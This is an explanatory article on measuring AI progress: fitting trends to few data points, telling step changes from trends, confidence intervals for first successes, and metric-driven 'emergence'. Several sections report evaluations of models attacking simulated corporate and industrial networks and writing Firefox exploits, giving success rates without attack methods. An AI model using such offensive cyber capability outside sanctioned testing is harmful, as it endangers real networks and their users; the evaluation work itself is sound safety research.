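# Step changes, continuous trends and curve fitting with few data points in AI capability

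## What counts as a step and what counts as a trend

Researchers who track AI progress test each new model on a set of tasks, plot its score against its release date, and draw a line through the points. The line is the trend. A step change is a single rise much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. The difference matters for planning around AI because a single step moves a forecast by a fixed amount, while a faster trend moves it further every year.

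In practice, steps and trends are hard to tell apart. The data series are short, often a dozen models or so, every score has some error, and people use "jump" for several events that have little in common.

### One data point

A data point consists of a model, a release date and a score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known series. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave each model 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and machine learning, and ran it about eight times on each. The model worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

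They dated each model by the day its developer first announced it, which can be well after training ended. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. METR also does not measure every public model. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts current figures, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a score.

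The score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks and attempts. Kwa and colleagues estimated its margin of error with a bootstrap. They randomly drew task families, tasks and attempts from their own data, with repeats, recomputed the result 10,000 times and looked at the spread. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes on the time-horizon scale explained below, with a wide 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In the same revision, GPT-5's score rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6, although the models were the same. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

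All the models share much of this error, since a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every score at once. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of their line more than any one model's position on it. The suite has since changed again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest results in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and far longer than the original ones.

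### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, and its score is usually the average success rate across them. A success rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so two models of very different ability can both score 0% on a test that is too hard for both.

A time horizon turns success rates into a length of time. Skilled people first do the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. (Where no such timing exists, METR uses an estimate.) METR then fits a curve for each model:

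p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit gives two values for each model, h and a slope β that sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. Since σ(x) is 0.8 at x = ln 4, or about 1.39, that length is h · e^(−1.39/β), with natural logarithms throughout. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, which is five times shorter. This is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

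A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. A model with that horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. METR's tracker gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula assumes that difficulty for a model rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 26 models and found difficulty almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. By that estimate, raising a horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

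A capability index is one score per model, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

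score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The time-horizon formula has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task instead of an estimated difficulty, and its slope is specific to the model rather than the benchmark.

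Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier (the models that set a new record on release) rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A single number doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their index predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

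Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons and found that each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by a roughly constant factor. Steady growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, which appears as a steepening curve when plotted in minutes.

### Four events that people call a jump

A first success is when a system completes a task on which every system tested earlier scored zero. A level shift is a step change after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher level. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth, with or without a level shift. A noisy high point is a measurement that came out too high while capability stayed on trend.

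An invented example helps to separate a step from a trend. Suppose that a new model appears every three months and that the first five score 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112 on a capability index. A straight line through these scores rises 12 points a year and gives 115, 118 and 121 for the next three models.

Suppose the sixth model scores exactly 115, and testers run every model ten times on one hard task with a difficulty of 121 and a slope α of 0.4. The index formula gives the first five models between a 0.02% and a 2.7% chance of success on each attempt, the sixth 8%, the seventh 23% and the eighth 50%. The eight models would likely complete 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 attempts, respectively. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had gone from never doing the task to sometimes doing it, even though the index scores had stayed on the same line throughout.

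Now let the sixth model score 121 instead.

| Event | Sixth model | Seventh model | Eighth model | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success only | 115 | 118 | 121 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Level shift | 121 | 124 | 127 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Slope change | 121 | 130 | 139 | 6, 12, 18 |
| Noisy high point | 121 | 118 | 121 | 6, 0, 0 |

When the sixth model comes out, nobody can tell the last three rows apart. By the eighth, the rows differ in whether the gap to the old line has stayed the same, widened or closed. Real scores are harder to classify because the seventh and eighth contain errors too. A frontier series can also mislead because it includes only record-setting models. In the noisy case, the seventh model drops out and the eighth only ties the record, so the chart shows a jump followed by a stall, although neither happened.

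Noise of this size is common. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models of the time. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models are tested on the same tasks, but METR still saw little reason to care whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

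The distinction between a level shift and a slope change matters most to a forecast. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and with a doubling time of 218 days the frontier would reach one month of working time (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

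In its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR claimed a change in slope. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's models have gained on the company's own capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of models affects whether the data look like a step or a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi conceded that public models alone could support a single step at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace, but argued that the unreleased models rule that out.

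### The size of a step, in time

Time ahead of trend is the distance of a new point above the old trend line, divided by the line's slope. In the invented series, the sixth model is 6 points above a line that climbs 12 points a year, so it arrived half a year early. Converting the gap to time makes it meaningful to readers who don't know the index, and lets them compare 6 points above trend on an index with 60 minutes above trend on a time horizon.

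The research project AI Impacts looked for sudden progress across the history of technology, measuring each step in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that was at 600 units, had been growing by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so after subtracting the five years that passed, the step is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded steps of more than ten years and called those of a hundred or more large. Those thresholds suit ship sizes better than language models, whose whole record is shorter than ten years, but two of the project's other practices work well for language models. AI Impacts did not infer a new growth rate from one surprising point, and generally started a new trend only at the third point. It also called a step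 "robust" only if it departed clearly from a well-established trend, because it is unsurprising when a new point misses a line through scattered data.

For an exponential trend, a model's distance from the trend line has to be measured in doublings. A model with twice the predicted time horizon is one doubling time ahead, and a model with four times the predicted horizon is two doubling times ahead. How much calendar time that represents depends on the estimated slope of the old trend. METR's January 2026 revision gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so a model one doubling above the trend is more than six months ahead on the longest baseline and about three months ahead on the shortest. If the old trend is nearly flat, a trivial gain can put a model decades ahead.

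### The shapes a trend can take

"The old line" can be a curve. The functional form is the type of curve the analyst assumes, and each form has a certain number of parameters, which are values that must be estimated from the data. The table lists common forms, where y is the score and t is the date. Its last two columns extrapolate a hypothetical time horizon that was 60 minutes a year ago and is 120 minutes today. Every curve passes through both points.

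| Form | Formula | Parameters | In one year (min) | In three years (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | 2 | 180 | 300 |
| Exponential | y = a · e^(bt) | 2 | 240 | 960 |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | 3 | 180 | 231 |
| Power law | y = a · (t − s)^b | 3, or 2 if the start date s is known | 205 | 462 |
| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | 2 | infinite | none |
| Piecewise linear | y = a + bt, plus d(t − c) after date c | 4 | 240 | 480 |

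Three of the rows need an extra assumption because two data points can determine at most two parameters. The logistic curve is assumed to have a ceiling L of 240 minutes, the power law to start four years ago, and the piecewise line to double its slope today.

An exponential has a constant doubling time. The doubling time of a power law with these values lengthens over time. A hyperbolic curve is superexponential, meaning its doubling time keeps shrinking, and it reaches infinity at date T. A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point m, and then levels off. A piecewise linear trend changes slope at a breakpoint, date c, and needs a fifth parameter if its level can also shift there.

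After one year the finite forecasts lie between 180 and 240 minutes, which is within the error of a single METR measurement. After three years the highest is four times the lowest. A similar disagreement has arisen over real data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a three-parameter logistic curve to 15 frontier models from the METR series, to which METR had fitted a two-parameter exponential. The logistic curve passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas an exponential has no inflection point. They presented their fit as evidence that such forecasts are fragile, and accepted that the data alone could not rule out either shape.

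When assessing a reported jump, it is best to start with the score: how many tasks and attempts it is based on, which scaffold was used, and how wide the uncertainty interval is. The scale comes next, because changing the metric can make a jump appear or disappear. After that, it makes sense to fit a curve to the earlier models' scores, test whether the new model departs from it by more than noise would explain, and only then forecast.

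## Reading a first success: what zero and three out of ten attempts show

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that a model had completed its "Cooling Tower" cyber range for the first time. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack from start to finish, and this one imitates an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed. In July AISI told Anthropic that no other model had completed the range since, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on that model's testing.

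Neither source gives the number of attempts made by the models that failed. The calculations below assume ten attempts for each model, the number AISI gave its strongest models on another range.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose that a model completes the range with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The number of successes k in n attempts then follows the binomial distribution:

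P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

An exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) contains every value of the true success rate, p, that is reasonably compatible with the result. If p were at the upper end, a result this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is set the same way for results this high or higher. With no successes in ten attempts, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives 31%. With three successes, the interval runs from 7% to 65%. Both intervals include 20%, so a model that failed all ten attempts and one that succeeded three times could have the same true success rate.

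Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem, r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. For 3/10 it gives an interval of 2 to 58%. For 0/10 the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the task impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such error bars are usually far too narrow for small benchmarks, and advised against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

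By the rule of three, if all n attempts fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the success rate, using ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. For ten failures it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact one-sided limit is 26%. Testers need about 300 failures without a success to rule out a success rate of 1%.

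Some zeros come from hundreds of attempts. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and Anthropic's version gives each model ten runs per flaw, or 410 in total. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploit in any run, so its average success rate across the 41 flaws is probably below 0.7%. Its rate on the easiest flaw could be much higher, because ten runs are too few to rule that out.

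### Three successes against none

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In the comparison of 3/10 with 0/10, three of the 20 attempts succeeded. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, any three of the 20 attempts would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 1,140 ways to pick three attempts from 20, and in 120 of them all three belong to the newer checkpoint, which is a probability of 10.5%. Adding the equal probability that all three belong to the other checkpoint gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

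This is weak evidence that the two models differ, and it is not evidence that they are equal. If one model fails all ten attempts, the other must succeed at least five times in ten for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With true rates of 0% and 30%, that would happen only 15% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss a real and important difference. Doubling the attempts at the same proportions, to 6/20 against 0/20, would give a p-value of 0.02. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates (by Newcombe's method) runs from −4 to +60 percentage points, which includes both zero and a very large gap.

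Bayesian methods, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend among their alternatives, more directly estimate how likely it is that one model is better than the other. If we start by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely for each model, and then update on the ten attempts, the probability that the model with three successes has the higher true rate is about 95%. This figure depends on the starting assumption and would be lower if we expected the two models to be similar. Still, anyone who had to choose the better model should clearly pick the one that succeeded.

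Failures by several other models strengthen the case. By July AISI had also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on "Cooling Tower". If each of them failed ten times, the comparison is 3/10 against 0/30, and the p-value falls to 0.01. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the successful model was singled out after the results were known. If all four models had the same true success rate, the chance that all three successes would come from the same model, whichever one it was, is four times as high, or about 5%.

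Partial progress also suggests that Mythos Preview is stronger than Opus 5 on this range. In its best attempts, Opus 5 captured three of the range's five flags, which mark stages of the attack. Mythos Preview completed the most steps on average, and Opus 5 came second, ahead of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for some of its lead, and the size of that lead is unknown because AISI did not give the averages. A real difference on this range is likely, but it is a narrow one, since AISI judged the three strongest models similarly capable at attacking small, weakly secured company networks.

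### "The Last Ones"

AISI's other range in the May report, "The Last Ones", is better documented. It simulates a 32-step corporate network attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completion, by an earlier checkpoint than the one that later solved "Cooling Tower".

| Model | Complete runs | Exact 95% interval |
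|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0/10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3/10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3/10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6/10 | 26 to 88% |
| Claude Opus 5, early snapshot | 8/10 | 44 to 97% |

Here we know how many attempts produced the zeros. AISI ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each and four older models five times each, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and all 40 attempts failed. Comparing this 0/40 with Mythos Preview's 3/10 gives a p-value of 0.006. This pooled test shows that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier models as a group, which any steady upward trend would also predict. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 alone, its immediate predecessor, again means comparing 3/10 with 0/10. The later checkpoint provides stronger evidence of an improvement over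 Opus 4.6, since 6/10 against 0/10 gives a p-value of 0.01.

The change is less abrupt when measured in steps completed. The first checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* adds that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best run, and concludes that the first completion does not imply a large jump in capability. The average supports that argument better than the best run does, because a best run is the maximum of ten noisy results and the last few steps may be the hardest. On "Doing Life", a newer 23-step range with some basic defences, Opus 5 got further than any other model, to step 22, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. No model has finished that range, although three have come within two steps of the end.

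Mythos Preview succeeded in 3/10 attempts at its first checkpoint and 6/10 at its second, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37, so these runs alone are not enough to establish any improvement. "Cooling Tower" also hints at an improvement, because the first checkpoint failed there and the later one succeeded. AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts on each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. Ten attempts can use a billion tokens, which helps explain why samples are so small. Small samples also make rankings unstable. *How good is Mythos?* put GPT-5.5 at 2/10, one success behind Mythos Preview's first checkpoint, and AISI's later count of 3/10 for GPT-5.5 made them equal.

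### A larger test: Firefox 147

Anthropic's Firefox 147 evaluation used a much larger sample than ten attempts, with 250 trials per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Opus 4.6 had found security flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test with 50 starting points, each a category of crashes, and ran each model five times from each one. A trial scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 1 for a full working exploit.

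The table combines results from several of Anthropic's system cards, ordered by score. The web page *Firefox 147* transcribes the percentages for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview from Anthropic's charts. The latest result comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Full exploits in 250 trials | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.8%) | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 68.8% |
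| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 (72.4%) | 84.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 (98.0%) | not stated |

The exact intervals are far apart, at 0.1 to 2.9% for Opus 4.6 and 66 to 78% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was further along than its two full exploits suggest, since it gained at least partial control in about one trial in seven.

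The intervals assume that the 250 trials are independent, which they are not. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, while its rate of at least partial control stayed about the same, at 85.2%. Opus 4.6's rates fell to roughly zero for full exploits and 7.6% for at least partial control. Mythos Preview kept a clear lead with and without the two bugs, but the 72.4% figure mostly measures how reliably it can exploit those two, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do on a different set.

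Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a sample contains groups of m related observations, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Dividing the number of observations by this factor gives the effective sample size. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by testing a small mathematical language model on sets of 100 school problems. When every problem came from a different template, the score varied between sets with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems are equivalent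 to about 13 unrelated ones.

In the Firefox evaluation, if the five trials from each starting point were perfect copies of one another, the 250 trials would give only as much information as 50 independent ones, but the gap between 0.8% and 72.4% would still be far too large to be due to chance. The shared bugs are a more serious problem because they link trials across starting points, and running more trials of the same kind cannot fix that. This problem is most extreme in the ranges. All ten attempts on "Cooling Tower" were on the same industrial network, so they cannot show how much the success rate would vary from one network to another.

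### What a zero depends on

A score of zero depends on the test setup, including the token budget, as well as on the model. In a separate set of narrower cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 was tested on the six longest with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved five on every attempt but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time. On the ranges, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, so a failure at that point shows only that the model could not finish within the budget. AISI ran some older models only up to 10 million tokens, so their zeros are not comparable with failures at 100 million.

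Each score also depends on the agent software used to run the model. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, ran most models in their own developers' software but ran two others, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, in Anthropic's Claude Code. On ExploitBench, Anthropic tested a small software change that prompted a model to keep trying when it gave up early. Mythos 5.1's average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 possible flags.

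Which runs count as failures depends on the scoring rules. *RangeFactory* (2026) built 1,148 ranges and gave each model one attempt per setting, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. It counted refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures, and reran attempts only when the infrastructure broke. Under these rules, a model that refuses every attack task would score zero, however skilled it was. Anthropic avoids this in its cyber evaluations by turning its safeguards off.

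Checkpoints can differ enough to turn a zero into a first success, as "Cooling Tower" shows. The reason for a failure also matters. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of that range, so its zero was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In the Firefox evaluation, the rate at which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained at least partial control rose from 4.4% to 12.0% without the two most exploitable bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected the rest.

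### At least one success in k attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 9.6% with ten and 63% with 100. More attempts can therefore produce a first success even if the models have not changed. Five models with a true rate of 1% and ten attempts each have a 39% chance of producing at least one success between them. At Opus 4.6's 0.8% success rate on Firefox 147, a test of ten attempts would have shown no successes 92% of the time. Someone who ran only ten trials per model would probably have reported that the ability appeared suddenly with Mythos Preview.

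The number of attempts also changes what a headline score means. AgentCyberRange reports pass@3, the share of tasks a model completes at least once in three tries. A model that completes a task in 30% of single attempts would score 66% on this measure. The higher number is relevant if a user can easily retry and recognise a success. An attacker on a real network may not get another try, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, a penalty that AISI's ranges don't have.

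The formula fails when attempts share a cause of failure. If a model lacks knowledge that a task requires, every attempt will fail. The formula also gives too high an answer when p is an average over tasks with different success rates. For example, METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. An average success rate of 50% over all the tasks near its horizon would imply a 99.9% chance of success within ten attempts, including on the ones it always failed. Error bars are also harder to get right. Qiu widened the intervals to allow for related problems, and they worked for single attempts. But for at least one success in 16 attempts, on the sets with ten templates, the widened 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time.

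### The minimum that a report should state

AISI's report on "Cooling Tower" gives the number of successes and attempts for the model that succeeded, and makes clear that it was a newer checkpoint. Without the number of failed attempts by other models, however, readers cannot calculate whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A report of a first success should state at least:

- the successes and attempts for the new model, with an exact or Bayesian interval
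- the same counts for each earlier model, including those that scored zero
- the checkpoint, agent software, and token and time limits for every model, and whether any of them differed
- how the testers counted refusals, early stops and technical faults
- the average partial progress of each model, as well as its best run
- how many separate tasks the attempts cover, and whether the successes relied on the same weakness or method
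- whether the headline figure is the success rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in several

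## Choosing the measure: when a jump comes from the scale

A task with many steps can turn steady progress into a sudden first success. Suppose that a task has 32 steps, that a model completes each one with probability q, and that the steps are independent. The model succeeds only if it gets every step right, so its success rate on the whole task is:

p = q^32

| Reliability per step (q) | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
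|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 99.9% |

If four successive models improve evenly from 0.80 to 0.95, testers who try each one ten times will most likely see no successes from the first three and about two from the fourth.

The formula can also be inverted to get the reliability of each step from the completion rate, q = p^(1/32). The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview had completion rates of 30% and 60% on AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", which correspond to a q of about 0.963 and 0.984. The completion rate doubled while the reliability of each step rose by only two percentage points, although the error rate per step fell by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

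Progress on longer tasks also becomes visible only at larger model sizes. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives how much larger the model must be when a test requires k parts of an answer to all be correct. If the error rate per part falls as a power of model size, with exponent α, the size at which success appears grows by a factor of k^(1/α). With 32 parts and an exponent of 0.5, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to succeed on the whole answer as often as on a single part.

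### What the formula leaves out

Real steps are not independent, and a model can often recover from a mistake. If a model with a q of 0.90 notices every failed step and gets one fresh try at it, its reliability per step rises to 0.99, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 72%. Learning to check its own work could cause a large jump even if the model became no better at getting any step right on the first try.

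One hard step has the opposite effect. If a model nearly always completes 31 of a task's 32 steps but completes the remaining one only 30% of the time, it completes the whole task about 30% of the time. The task's success rate then rises almost point for point with improvement on the hard step and barely changes with improvement on the others.

Reliability can also vary between attempts, for example because the model starts some with a good plan and others with a bad one. If q is 0.99 in half of the attempts and 0.91 in the other half, the average is 0.95, but the whole task succeeds 39% of the time instead of 19%.

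The formula fits "The Last Ones" only roughly. If each run ended at its first failed step, the averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint would imply completion rates of about 22% and 46%. AISI observed 0 completions in 10 attempts for Opus 4.6 and 3 in 10 for the Mythos Preview checkpoint. Ten attempts are too few to reject either prediction, but both are higher than the observed rates, as they would be if later steps were harder.

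### The dispute over emergent abilities

The idea that a measure can create a jump was central to a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They compared models by size and training computation, not by release date. An ability that jumps at a certain size also jumps over time only if developers move past that size quickly.

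Their evidence came from published results for five families of models. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

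The model size at which an ability appears depends on more than the ability itself. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the measure as a possible cause. For six of the tasks, they examined cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell steadily even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right in every part, and because the loss did not show at what model size a jump would occur.

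Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the measure was the main cause. They started from the common finding that loss falls as a power of model size. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c and α are constants and α is negative, its probability of producing the correct token is:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

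For an answer of L tokens, two ways of scoring the same output then behave very differently:

exact match ≈ p^L

edit distance ≈ L · (1 − p)

Exact match gives credit only for a perfect answer. Edit distance counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct it. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the probability of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. Exact match then goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

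The derivation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that neither is true, and tested the idea on real models.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump at the largest model. Under edit distance, which gives partial credit, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, the smaller models' exact-match scores were also no longer zero, and every model did better than chance.

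They also attributed apparent jumps to gaps in size between the models. The two largest GPT-3 models had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference with no model in between, so even a gradual rise over that range would look like a single step on a chart.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The claims involved only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and over 92% of them relied on exact match or multiple-choice grade. This would be less striking if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. A more direct test rescored tasks on which LaMDA had appeared to jump in multiple-choice grade. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities that a model assigns and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. BIG-Bench also has roughly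 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, so some would show a jump by chance.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. The average error of networks that compress and rebuild pictures fell smoothly. When the researchers counted the share of pictures with an error below a fixed limit, the ability appeared suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics caused all the reported ones, and the paper explicitly does not rule out real emergent abilities.

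Multiple-choice grade can produce a jump even when answers are short. A question scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can flip the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. The recorded score on one question jumps, but the average over many questions rises gradually if they pass their thresholds at different model sizes. A sudden rise in the average therefore suggests that many questions flipped at about the same size. Splitting the benchmark into easy and hard subsets can show whether they did.

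### Objections to the "mirage"

Exact match is often the right measure, because users need the whole answer. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, and an intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network. When whole-task success jumps, the practical consequences can jump too, even if performance on the individual steps improved smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail metric but gradually on a finer one. Such an ability is emergent if the word means suddenly useful, but it may not be if the word means impossible to foresee, since someone tracking the finer metric could have predicted it.

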